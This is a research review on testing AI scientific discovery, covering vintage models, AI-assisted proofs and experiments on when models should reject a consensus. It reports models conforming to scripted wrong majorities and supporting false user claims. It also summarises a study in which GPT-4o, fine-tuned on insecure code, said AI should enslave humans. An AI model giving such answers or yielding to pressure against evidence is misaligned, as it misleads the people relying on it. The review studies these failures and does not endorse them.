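Vintage models, which are trained only on text from before a chosen date, allow a much wider range of tests because everything that happened afterwards is new to them. Researchers cannot get the same effect by giving a modern model an earlier cutoff date in its prompt. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that this does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially if that knowledge has only a causal connection to the question. For example, a modern model asked to explain Mercury's orbit as a physicist in 1911 would might lean towards curved space without mentioning Einstein.

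Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe one of the largest vintage models in *Introducing talkie*. The model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases, none published after 1930. They tested it on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*, measuring how many bits per byte it needed to encode each one. The model needs fewer bits for text to which it assigns a higher probability. The number of bits rose for events after the cutoff, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

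This is a weak measure of foresight. The model would assign a low probability to a report about a satellite or a transistor because of its vocabulary alone, even if it could infer that such devices might be possible. The researchers call the test an early attempt and plan better ones.

Their programming experiment tests reusable procedures more directly. They trained pairs of models with the same architecture, one on text from before 1931 and the other on modern web text. Both had to write programs in Python, which appeared in 1991, given a few randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt. Each had 100 attempts at every problem. The models trained on the older text produced some correct programs, even though that text contained nothing about digital computers.

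A model cannot write even a short program in a language it does not know by recalling facts, so it has to work out the rules from the examples and apply them to a new problem. But with 100 attempts, some successes may be luck, and some problems may need only a small change to an example. The comparison with the modern twin shows how much web text helps, but it cannot separate the effect of facts about Python from the effect of worked programs, because web text contains a lot of both.

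Levine and colleagues describe vintage models as free of contamination by construction. This holds only if every document is dated correctly and nothing modern enters at a later stage. A single reprint with a recent preface could reveal how a story ended. Scanning is another risk because the newest text-recognition software uses language models that can insert present-day facts into old pages. The developers of talkie used conventional software for this reason.

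Fine-tuning can leak later knowledge too. According to *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), the vintage model GPT-1900 learned to follow instructions from answers that a modern model had written freely. The paper's own model, TypewriterLM, learned from answers that stay close to the wording of historical sources. The paper also tests for leakage by asking models about events before and after their cutoffs. If a model gets much right about the later events, it was trained on text from after its cutoff.

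Vintage models are also still weak. The largest ones in that comparison recalled only a modest fraction of the events before their cutoffs. TypewriterLM did about as well on school science questions as GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model. A failure to anticipate later science would therefore be weak evidence of what language models in general can do.

### Could a model from 1911 find general relativity?

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity on its own, as Einstein did in 1915. The theory explains gravity as the curvature of space and time. Talkie is unsuitable for this test because physicists had written about the theory for 15 years before its training cutoff. Its developers suggest testing it on later work, including Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, and Chester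 Carlson's 1942 patent for xerography, the process behind photocopiers.

Other vintage models have suitable cutoff dates. *GPT-1905* has 3.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 40 billion tokens of text, ending just before Einstein's 1905 papers. That text covers Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of the electron, but not special relativity or the photon. No one appears to have reported that this or any other vintage model has arrived at either theory of relativity.

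The nearest attempt is *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*. Its developers used reinforcement learning to train a version of GPT-1900 to reason about observations that 19th-century physics could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect and radioactive decay. The model has to work out why the physics it knows fails. This version scored 0.58 on the developers' physics test, and a later one did better.

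Such a test is much easier than making the discovery, because the developers have already picked out the observations that turned out to matter. A physicist in 1900 had many unexplained results and no way to know which ones required a new theory. Training may also supply part of the answer. If the scoring rewards explanations that sound like 20th-century physics, reinforcement learning will move the model towards that physics, whether or not the model could have reached it without that reward.

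The choice of 1911 also makes Hassabis's test easier than it looks. In 1907, Einstein published one of the theory's central ideas, that the effects of gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. A model with a 1911 cutoff could have learned this idea if its training text included German. It would then have to find the right mathematics, which took Einstein several more years. A 1905 cutoff would test whether the model could find both the idea and the mathematics.

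A fair test also needs strict scoring. General relativity accounts for a drift in Mercury's orbit of about 43 arcseconds per century without any adjustable parameters, and it predicts that starlight passing the Sun bends twice as much as a Newtonian estimate predicts. A model's theory should produce both results. The model should also have to choose its best theory itself, because if a modern physicist searches through 10,000 attempts and recognises the right one, the physicist has made the judgement that Einstein had to make.

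### Unsolved problems in mathematics

Current models are far more capable than vintage ones, and unsolved problems can test them on answers that nobody has published. *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) recounts two cases. In February 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth described how Claude Opus 4.6 had solved a combinatorics problem that he had worked on for several weeks. The model took a few hours and about 30 rounds of exploration. In May an unreleased OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

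Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than n. The model found a family of counterexamples using algebraic number theory. The tools already existed, but Jeannot writes that nobody had thought of applying them to this problem. Uzunoglu and colleagues describe the counterexamples as externally verified.

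Software can also do the checking. According to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026), a Google DeepMind system solved nine of Erdős's open problems, two of which had been unsolved for 56 years. The system wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check that every step follows from the previous ones. Nobody has to trust the model's reasoning, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the question Erdős asked, and that no forgotten paper already contains the solution, because the model might have read it.

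Some results are easy to check without special software. In July Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which he had found with Claude Fable 5. The conjecture is that a map defined by polynomials has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches small volumes, is the same nonzero number everywhere. One can check a counterexample by computing the determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place.

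Other claims need much more work from experts. OpenAI announced in September that a model had helped construct a solution of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, that breaks down after a finite time. Uzunoglu and colleagues also mention this result, but their source is OpenAI itself. An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still only a claim when Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) mentioned it in November.

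The announced successes show that a model can sometimes find a new truth, but we cannot tell how reliably it does so because the number of attempts is unknown.

These results are still strong evidence that models do more than recall facts. A correct proof of an open problem requires many steps that fit together, so a model cannot guess one the way it might guess a number.

### New combinations and new explanations

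A proof settles a mathematical question, but a theory in physics also has to agree with observations. Science 2.0 makes this point about quantum gravity, for which physicists have several consistent theories but no experiment to decide between them. In November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page preprint on quantum gravity after working extensively with GPT-6 Astra. IO+ reports that the theory reproduces a known formula for the entropy of black holes, but that the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim found problems caused by the AI and the mathematical physicist Peter Woit called the work a "publicity stunt".

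Some researchers think that language models cannot invent a new physical theory. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) builds on the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who distinguished abduction from deduction and induction. Abduction means proposing something that would explain a surprising result. Astronomers reasoned this way when they attributed the drift in Mercury's orbit to an unseen planet, which they called Vulcan. They had good reason to, since the same kind of reasoning had led them to Neptune.

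Zahavy accepts that language models can do induction and much deduction. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he also accepts that they can choose among known explanations, as a doctor does with symptoms. But he thinks they cannot invent a kind of cause that no text describes. Newton's theory had passed nearly every test when Einstein began, so a system that only tries to reduce its errors would have added Vulcan, a planet proposed to explain Mercury's orbit, and stopped there. Zahavy thinks Einstein went further because he could imagine the physical experience of falling freely, which a model trained on text cannot do.

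Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, agree that models lack something but doubt that it is a body. Their example is Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in units of

E = hν,

where ν is the frequency of the radiation and h is a constant. Classical physics implied that a hot object should emit infinite energy at high frequencies. If energy comes in units, high-frequency radiation requires units too large for the available heat to supply often, and the total becomes finite. Planck needed no bodily experience to think of this.

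On their account, neither induction nor deduction could have produced the idea. Deduction from the classical assumptions leads to the infinite energy, because one of those assumptions is that energy is continuous. Induction would have produced only a formula that fitted the measurements. Planck had to change the set of possible explanations, and they argue that he did so because the penalty for keeping the old set had become too great. They propose that a system can generate a new basic assumption only if its errors carry a physical penalty that grows with their size. A language model uses the same computation for a true token as for a false one, so its errors carry no such penalty.

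As evidence, Balani and Panda cite tests of Llama models by Gamal Eldin. A version with 70 billion parameters answered every question about established results correctly but only 17% of those that required reasoning far beyond familiar cases. Its uncertainty about the next token, measured as entropy, hardly changed. They also cite a benchmark by Sun and Saparov in which models had to find the simplest hypothesis that explained some observations. The models did reasonably well in simple artificial worlds and much worse in complex ones, even after reinforcement learning.

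These results suggest that the tested models often did not detect when a problem was beyond their abilities. That is a serious weakness in a scientist, but it does not show that a model can't propose a new assumption. Balani and Panda also prove that the entropy of a model's output depends only on its parameters, its sampling temperature and the text in its context. The same is true of everything a model computes, including a correct judgement that a theory has serious problems, so the proof cannot rule out such judgements.

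The claim that difficulty places no burden on a model is also doubtful. Banfi and colleagues found that longer reasoning traces tend to end in wrong answers, and a longer trace uses more energy. Difficulty therefore does burden a reasoning model, although nothing forces the model to give up an assumption in response. Planck's burden was years of work and damage to a theory he trusted. His brain did not use more energy in proportion to the error of the classical prediction.

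Planck's case is also closer to induction and deduction than Balani and Panda suggest. The name "ultraviolet catastrophe" for the infinite energy dates from 1911. Planck was responding to new measurements at long wavelengths, which in October 1900 contradicted the formula he had been defending. He found a new formula that fitted the data, then spent two months looking for a derivation. He got one by adapting a counting method that Ludwig Boltzmann had developed in the 1870s. The units of energy entered as a step in that calculation, and physicists only later treated them as a fact about nature.

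This history supports the best reply to the objection, which is that a new explanation can come from combining known methods. Planck combined Boltzmann's counting with a formula taken from data, much as the OpenAI model applied algebraic number theory to a problem about distances. Balani and Panda report a related reply by Farmer, who thinks that some abduction consists of recognising two known things as the same. Einstein's starting point may be an example, since physicists had long known that the mass that resists acceleration equals the mass that gravity acts on. Zheng-Xin replies that Richard Feynman later derived Einstein's equations mostly by deduction from quantum field theory. This is less helpful for Hassabis's test, because quantum field theory did not exist in 1911.

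The reply is limited because Erdős's question had a fixed meaning before the model began, and answering it did not require changing a definition or an axiom. Balani and Panda restrict their claim to the physical sciences, so successes in mathematics do not refute it. Jeannot also considers it unproven that AI can produce a change of paradigm. A vintage model whose training text ended in September 1900 could provide a direct test. It would receive the October measurements and Boltzmann's papers, with no hint that classical physics was at fault. If it fitted the curve and then proposed discrete units of energy, it would have repeated Planck's step. If it produced only the formula, Balani and Panda's account of induction would look much stronger.

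## Recognising that a consensus may be wrong

Someone has to suspect that an accepted theory is wrong before it can be replaced, but most such suspicions are mistaken. In September 2011, after months of looking for an error, the OPERA collaboration reported that neutrinos, very light particles that pass easily through rock, had travelled from Geneva to central Italy and arrived about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. Like Shechtman's crystals, the result contradicted the textbooks, but in this case the result was wrong. The team later found a badly connected fibre-optic cable in its timing system.

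Judging such disputes well requires warranted dissent, a disposition to reject a consensus because of the evidence, and to do so more often when the consensus is wrong than when it is right. Warranted dissent is harder to test than a habit such as checking a sum, because nobody knows the answer while a dispute is open.

### Three behaviours that look alike

A model can judge the Shechtman and OPERA cases correctly without weighing any evidence, by remembering how they ended. A model that doubts every consensus also weighs no evidence, but it will at least be right about Shechtman. Disguising a case by changing its identifying names and details helps to tell these behaviours apart.

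| Case | Remembers past errors | Doubts every consensus | Dissents when warranted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous, consensus wrong | Rejects it | Rejects it | Rejects it |
| Famous, consensus right | Accepts it | Rejects it | Accepts it |
| Disguised, consensus wrong | Guesses | Rejects it | Often rejects it |
| Disguised, consensus right | Guesses | Rejects it | Seldom rejects it |

All three models would get full marks on a quiz about famous scientific mistakes. A test can identify the model that doubts by habit by including cases in which the consensus was right, and the model that only remembers by disguising the cases.

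Models do not always recall past errors either. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct confidently repeating a scientific claim without taking proper account of its later correction. Learning about the correction would give a model one more fact, but that fact would not help it spot a bad claim that nobody has corrected yet.

It can also be hard to establish what the consensus is. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (2026) used language models to chart opinion in the literature on high-temperature superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance at unusually high temperatures. The consensus differed between families of materials and changed over time, and even the paper's authors struggled to agree completely. The paper also warns that citation patterns do not necessarily reflect the truth. A good test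 case therefore needs a precise question, a date, and an outcome that later evidence settled.

### A test with disguised histories

The closest thing to such a test is a small experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), which is mainly about how automated discovery systems decide what to accept. The researchers gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b pairs of competing scientific accounts and asked it which was the "reinterpretation", meaning the one that makes the same predictions with less structure.

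Three of the five pairs came from history. Einstein's relativity competed with Lorentz's theory of the aether, an undetectable medium that was supposed to carry light. Shechtman's quasicrystals competed with Pauling's twinned crystals. The third pair explained why distant supernovae observed in the late 1990s looked fainter than expected. Either an unknown "dark energy" was speeding up the expansion of the universe, or grey dust was dimming the light. The researchers made up the other two pairs as controls.

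The model judged three versions of each pair, 12 times each. The first version used the real names. The second replaced every name but kept the statistics on how well each account fitted the data. The third replaced the names and left out the statistics. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Pair | Real names | Names replaced | Names replaced, no statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy and grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
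| Relativity and the aether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals and twinning | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two invented pairs | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% | 53% |

The model did well when it had the real names but no better than guessing when it didn't. The researchers conclude that on these episodes it "behaves as though recalling rather than judging". The fit statistics made no difference, so a lack of numerical evidence does not explain the failure.

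Relativity was the exception. The researchers think the model recognised the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2), which gives the size of relativistic effects at speed v and looks the same whatever the variables are called. Excluding the relativity pair, the model was right in 17 of 48 trials (35%) when the names were replaced and 20 of 48 (42%) when the statistics were also missing. A disguise therefore has to cover equations and characteristic numbers as well as names.

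The invented pairs complicate the conclusion about recall. The model had no historical outcome to remember for them, yet its accuracy fell from 83% to 25% when meaningless symbols replaced the names. Part of the drop could have come from the problem becoming harder to understand, because a reader can tell from a word such as "dust", but not from a symbol, that an account adds an ingredient. Giving the renamed pairs to physicists would show how much information they still contain.

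The experiment is also very small. It tested one model on five episodes, so it cannot show how language models behave in general, and the researchers do not claim that it does. The paper calculates a probability of about 5 in a billion that guessing would produce the result with real names, but this treats the 60 trials as independent when they are 12 repetitions of five questions.

More importantly, the model did not have to identify which account was right. An account can be simpler than its rival and still be false, and many disputes do not involve a reinterpretation. The quasicrystal account and Pauling's twinning account predicted different patterns of spots, so observation could decide between them. The same paper gives a current example from astronomy, the rotation of the galaxy NGC 3198. A dark matter model and a rival modified gravity theory fit the measured speeds unequally well,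 so the paper's criterion for a reinterpretation does not apply. A test of warranted dissent would require the model to judge whether the evidence justifies rejecting the accepted view, and would include disputes like OPERA's, where the evidence does not.

### Evidence against a model's own consensus

A larger experiment did include both right and wrong consensuses, although each consensus was among a single model's own answers. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) studied a medical question-answering system that asks the same model each question eight times. If the answers differ, the system searches for documents and tries again, for up to eight rounds. With the model Qwen3-8B, all eight answers agreed in the first round on 746 questions (59%) in MedQA, a set of medical examination questions. The unanimous answer was wrong on 100 of these (13.4%). On a much harder set of expert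 questions, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

Eight answers from one model are not independent, because an error learned in training can affect them all. The researchers therefore challenged each unanimous answer. The model wrote search queries for evidence against it, the system retrieved up to eight documents, and the model answered eight more times with those documents in view. The researchers gave it a "devil's advocate" instruction to examine the answer critically but change it only if the evidence justified doing so. They counted a flip whenever the original answer lost its majority.

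Across three sets of medical questions, Qwen3-8B changed 14.0% to 26.5% of its wrong unanimous answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of its right ones. It therefore met the numerical condition for warranted dissent. To find out why, the researchers varied the instruction and the documents separately on the MedQA questions.

| Instruction | Documents | Wrong answers flipped | Right answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
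| Devil's advocate | Counter-evidence | 14.0% | 4.2% |
| Devil's advocate | None | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Devil's advocate | Unrelated | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Neutral | Counter-evidence | 12.0% | 3.6% |

The instruction alone flipped none of the 746 answers, and unrelated documents flipped hardly any. The relevant documents had nearly the same effect without the devil's advocate. These controls are much better than those in most studies of disagreement, and they rule out a simple habit of giving way when challenged.

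They do not show how much of the judgement was the model's. A true medical statement usually has few good documents against it, whereas a false one may have many. A model that believed whatever it had just read would therefore change its wrong answers more often than its right ones, without weighing the evidence itself. Giving the model equally persuasive documents against right and wrong answers would test this. The dissent was also unusual because it moved the model towards the human consensus. When the model corrected itself, it replaced its own mistake with an answer that medical examiners already accepted.

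### How often is a dissenter right?

A flip is evidence that the original answer was wrong, but how strong it is depends on how many answers were wrong to begin with. Suppose that 13.4% of unanimous answers are wrong, as on MedQA, and take flip rates of 20% for wrong answers and 4% for right ones as an illustration. Bayes' rule gives

P(wrong | flipped) = (0.134 × 0.20) / (0.134 × 0.20 + 0.866 × 0.04) ≈ 0.44.

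Out of 1,000 unanimous answers, 134 are wrong, and the model gives up about 27 of them. The other 866 are right, and it gives up about 35. So although the model is five times as likely to give up a wrong answer as a right one, most of the answers it gives up are right.

The measured rates on MedQA are less favourable. Fourteen of the 100 wrong answers flipped, and so did about 27 of the 646 right ones, so only about 34% of the flipped answers had been wrong. Replacing every flipped answer would have lost about 27 right answers and gained at most 14. Wang and colleagues sensibly used flips as a reason to withhold an answer and refer the question to a clinician. They combined the flips with a measure of whether the eight explanations supported one another. With a limit of 15% on the error rate, the system answered 55% of the unanimous questions, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong.

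The same arithmetic shows when changing one's mind improves accuracy. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, work it out for yes-or-no questions, where giving up a wrong answer always produces a right one. Let a be the share of initial answers that are right, h the share of right answers that the model reverses, and b the share of wrong answers that it reverses. The change in accuracy is

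(1 − a)b − ah,

which is positive only if

b / h > a / (1 − a).

If a model is right 90% of the time, reversing answers improves its accuracy only if it is more than nine times as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a right one. With a = 0.9, b = 20% and h = 5%, it gains 2 percentage points and loses 4.5. On MedQA, the ratio of flip rates was 14.0 / 4.2, or about 3.3, while the break-even ratio for the unanimous answers was 0.866 / 0.134, or about 6.5. A model with b greater than h can tell wrong views from right ones to some extent, but acting on its doubts improves accuracy only if b / h exceeds the break-even ratio, which rises with the reliability of the consensus.

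If 99% of the textbook claims in a mature science are true, a model must be more than 99 times as likely to reject a false claim as a true one for most of its rejections to be right. A model that falls short of that ratio can still be useful by recommending another measurement, which is much less disruptive than abandoning a theory.

### When an expert disagrees

Tang and Lin measured these rates on 1,989 questions in medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt that should settle the answer. Five models answered once, then reconsidered under three conditions: with no opponent, after "another assistant" gave the opposite answer, and after an assistant specialised in the field did so. In the main experiment, the opponent gave no reasons.

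Expert disagreement lowered the accuracy of all five models, by 1.9 to 16.1 percentage points. Every model reversed its wrong answers more readily than its right ones, but not by enough to keep its accuracy from falling. Two models with publicly available weights were four to six times as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a right one, about 20% below the ratio they needed to break even. Three commercial models were at most 2.9 times as likely, but needed ratios of roughly 5 to 9. Claude Opus 4.8, one of the newer models tested on a separate set of 250 questions, did better than break even. That set used different prompts, so the result is not directly comparable with those for the older models.

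The word "specialised" had a separate effect that varied between models. GPT-4o-mini abandoned 16.9% of its right answers when challenged by the expert and 10.0% when challenged by the anonymous assistant, and the label lowered its accuracy by 5.2 points. Gemini 2.0 Flash reversed less often for the expert, and its accuracy rose by 2.4 points. Counting reversals would therefore have misrepresented the harm. In a more controlled test, where both opponents gave the same two-sentence argument, the label still raised reversals by 4.4 to 5.6 points in three models and by an average of 2.0 points in four newer ones.

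It is reasonable for a model to give extra weight to a specialist. The scripted opponent always contradicted the model, so it was right only when the model was wrong, which for most of these models was between 10% and 17% of the time. A model that had learned to trust real specialists, who are right more often than that, would therefore lose accuracy here. However, the excerpt should have allowed the model to check the opponent's claim, and a model capable of warranted dissent would have gone back to it.

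### Majorities that are wrong and doubters who are wrong

A model that yields to a majority may still have what it needs to disagree. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked models questions with a hidden intermediate step, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. A model has to think of Spain to answer Madrid, but nobody in the conversation mentions Spain. After a model answered correctly, three scripted agents gave the same wrong answer, and the model answered again. Qwen3.5-4B switched to the majority's answer 8% of the time, Gemma-4-E4B 25%, Qwen3.6-27B 39% and Llama-3.1-8B 90%.

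The researchers then looked for the unspoken step in the models' internal activity using the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates which words a pattern of activity makes the model more likely to produce. They measured how often the step was among the lens's top 100 words for the switched answers, and subtracted the rate at which an unrelated place or institution appeared there.

| Model | Earlier answer visible | Earlier answer hidden |
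|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.03 | 0.25 |

With its earlier answer hidden, a model could not simply work backwards from "Madrid" to "Spain", yet all four models still represented the step that leads to the right answer while they gave the wrong one. Ni and Zou stress that this does not show what a model believes, since it may compute "Spain" whenever it reads the question. When they strengthened the activity associated with the original step, Qwen3.5-4B returned to its original answer in up to 41% of cases, compared with 8% when they strengthened an unrelated step. The effect was weaker in Qwen3.6-27B and absent in the other two models.

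So failing to dissent does not always mean that a model lacks the relevant facts. But the models' conformity also depended heavily on what text they were shown. Qwen3.5-4B gave in to the majority 8% of the time when it could see its earlier answer and 89% of the time when the researchers hid that answer, although the question and the majority's claim were the same. The rate should not change that much if the model has a stable tendency to weigh evidence.

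Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, studied the reverse situation, in which the consensus is right and a user doubts it without giving evidence. Three small models answered questions about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution, with the user's attitude ranging from neutral to strongly sceptical. None of the models responded to scepticism by presenting the science as one opinion among several. On climate change, Llama-3.1-8B used about three times as much language asserting the consensus when the user was strongly sceptical. Qwen2.5-7B asserted it somewhat more, in a softer tone, and Mistral-7B's answers hardly changed.

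Cheon argues that Mistral kept to the consensus only because it failed to register the doubt. A simple classifier could tell sceptical from neutral conversations perfectly from the internal activity of Llama and Qwen, but was right only 72% of the time for Mistral. The argument is plausible but not secure. The confidence intervals imply that each classifier was tested on only about 50 examples. Mistral's answers also stated the consensus more strongly after five rounds of growing scepticism, so it must have registered some of the doubt.

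The other models were not always firm either. Over the same five rounds, Llama corrected climate myths more strongly but stated established facts less firmly. When the user was sceptical about vaccines, it corrected myths slightly less strongly, the opposite of what it did on climate. A general tendency to hold a view until evidence counts against it should not vary by topic like this.

Neither of these studies can measure warranted dissent, because a model that never changed its position would look ideal in both. Ni and Zou used only questions that the model had already answered correctly, and in Cheon's study the models defended established science. The studies show how pressure affects a correct answer, but to measure warranted dissent they would also need matching cases in which the model starts out wrong and the majority or the sceptic has good evidence.

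### Doubting false claims and true ones

Scoring both kinds of case separately can change the assessment of a model. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, collected about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. They turned each claim into five requests, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an article supporting the claim with citations. A model had to agree with true claims and disagree with false ones. The table shows the results for four models with and without a reasoning trace.

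| Model | True claims, no trace | True claims, with a trace | False claims, no trace | False claims, with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76.8% | 69.8% | 54.7% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.0% | 77.3% | 59.7% | 66.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.4% | 82.8% | 71.6% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.2% | 86.2% | 68.6% | 73.7% |

With reasoning, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose by 12.5 points on false claims but fell by 7.0 points on true ones, for an overall gain of only 2.8 points. Part of the improvement on false claims therefore probably came from a greater tendency to disagree with any claim, true or false. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved on both kinds of claim, which suggests better judgement.

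These claims were a user's beliefs rather than a scientific consensus, and the requests supplied no evidence, so a model could reject a false claim by recalling the right fact. The failures tell us more about the models' reasoning habits. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 answers in which two models had supported false claims. In 57% of them, the model expressed uncertainty in its reasoning trace but still supported the claim. In most of those traces, the model went on to make small errors while gathering support for the claim, and built its later steps on those errors.

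### Can training instil the disposition?

Narrow training can change how a model behaves far outside the training topic. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, saying, for example, that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, it did so about 20% of the time. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The change therefore depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions, not on the flawed code alone.

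This result makes it plausible that examples from a few sciences could affect a model's judgement in others. However, the model in that experiment became worse in general, whereas warranted dissent requires a model to respond differently to good and bad evidence. Training only on examples of heroic dissenters could easily produce a model that rejects a consensus even when the evidence supports it.

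Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) addressed this danger in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*. They generated conversations in which one model tried to persuade another, sometimes towards a right answer and sometimes towards a wrong one, and trained models to prefer the replies that led to the right answer. Models that learned only to resist persuasion became bad at accepting good corrections, and models that learned only to accept it became easy to mislead. Training on both made models more resistant to misinformation and gave the best results on a mixture of good and bad persuasion. In debates between a stronger and a weaker model, it also made the outcome depend less on which model spoke first.

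This is the best evidence that training can improve the gap itself. However, the questions had known answers, and many were trivia. A model can do well on such questions by using facts it already has to judge which of the two answers is more plausible. In a dispute like Shechtman's, those facts support the wrong side. The textbooks of 1982 made a tenfold crystal look impossible, so a model that chose the more plausible answer would have rejected it.

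More recent work shows how easily training can shift a general attitude instead. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) compares models trained on reactions that express opposite beliefs about oneself, such as being competent or incompetent. In five training runs on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, those trained towards incompetence said "I don't know" 6.8 to 15.8 points more often than those trained towards competence. They were also 9.2 to 13.9 points more likely to stop after being told they were wrong. Training on reactions about worth, a different belief, raised this stopping rate by 11 to 13 points in four of the five runs. The training therefore seems to have produced a broad lack of confidence rather than better judgement, which would lead a model to say "I don't know" mainly when it was about to make a mistake.

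Texts that express an outdated consensus may have little effect on a model's views. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned a model with 110 million parameters on astronomy texts that put the Earth at the centre of the universe. Before fine-tuning, 3.3% of the model's continuations were explicitly geocentric, compared with 1.9% afterwards. The model learned the style of the old texts without adopting their position. It was too small to write coherent arguments about cosmology, so a larger model might behave differently. Even so, researchers have to measure a model's conclusions, because a change in its vocabulary can be mistaken for a change in its views.

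No one appears to have trained a model on histories of overturned consensus and tested whether it judged other disputes better. The studies above suggest that such training could improve the model's judgement, that it could equally make the model contrarian, and that existing tests could not reliably distinguish these outcomes.

### An experiment that could settle it

The training data would consist of texts about past disputes in a few fields, say geology, medicine and astronomy. The consensus fell in half of these disputes and survived a serious challenge in the rest. Each text would work through the dispute as it stood before anyone knew the outcome, covering what each side predicted, which observations existed, what else could explain them, and how often reports of such observations turn out to be mistaken.

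Three copies of the same model would receive different versions of this material.

| Group | Facts of each dispute | Reasoning about the evidence | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Yes | Yes | Overturned and upheld |
| Facts only | Yes | No | Overturned and upheld |
| Dissenters only | Yes | Yes | Overturned |

The facts-only group is the main control. Its texts would state the same claims, observations, dates and outcomes at the same length, but would not connect the evidence to a conclusion. If this group improved as much as the reasoning group, the histories would have helped by supplying facts. The dissenters-only group would show how much contrarianism the training can produce.

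The test would use disputes from other fields, such as physics and economics. Researchers would change the names, numbers, units and equations, then ask the model which real episode each case resembles and discard any case it recognised. They would also base the descriptions on documents written before the dispute was settled. A writer who knows that Shechtman won may describe his measurements more respectfully than Pauling's objections, and the model could infer the outcome from the tone.

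Each case would also have a second version in which one observation is different. For the disguised quasicrystal dispute, this version could include the extra rows of spots that Pauling's twinned crystals would have produced. The consensus would then be right, and a model that weighed the evidence should accept it, even though the text is almost the same. A third version would leave out the observations, to check whether the model is relying on the tone of the text or on recognising the case.

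The score for each group is G, the gap between its rejection rates for wrong and right consensuses, and the result of interest is how much larger G is for the reasoning group than for the facts-only group. Suppose that the facts-only group rejects 15% of all consensuses, right or wrong, while the reasoning group rejects 30% of the wrong ones and 15% of the right ones. Its G is then larger by 15 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that at the usual 5% level of significance, the experiment needs about

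n = 7.84 × (0.30 × 0.70 + 3 × 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.15² ≈ 206

disputes of each kind. Giving both groups the same cases would probably reduce this number. The disguised-history test had five pairs, and history may not supply 200 well-documented consensuses that fell in the chosen fields. Researchers could make up the difference with simulated worlds, in which they set the true laws themselves and generate the measurements and a mistaken consensus from them.

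If only the reasoning group's gap grew, and it grew in the new fields, the model would have learned a disposition that transfers. If the gap grew only in the training fields, the model would have learned how to judge disputes in geology or medicine. If it rejected right and wrong consensuses more often by the same amount, it would have learned to be contrarian. Even a successful result would need the break-even calculation. A model that rejected 30% of wrong consensuses and 15% of right ones would have a gap of 15 points, but it would be only twice as likely to reject a wrong consensus as a right one. Following its rejections would be justified only in a field where more than a third of the accepted views were wrong.
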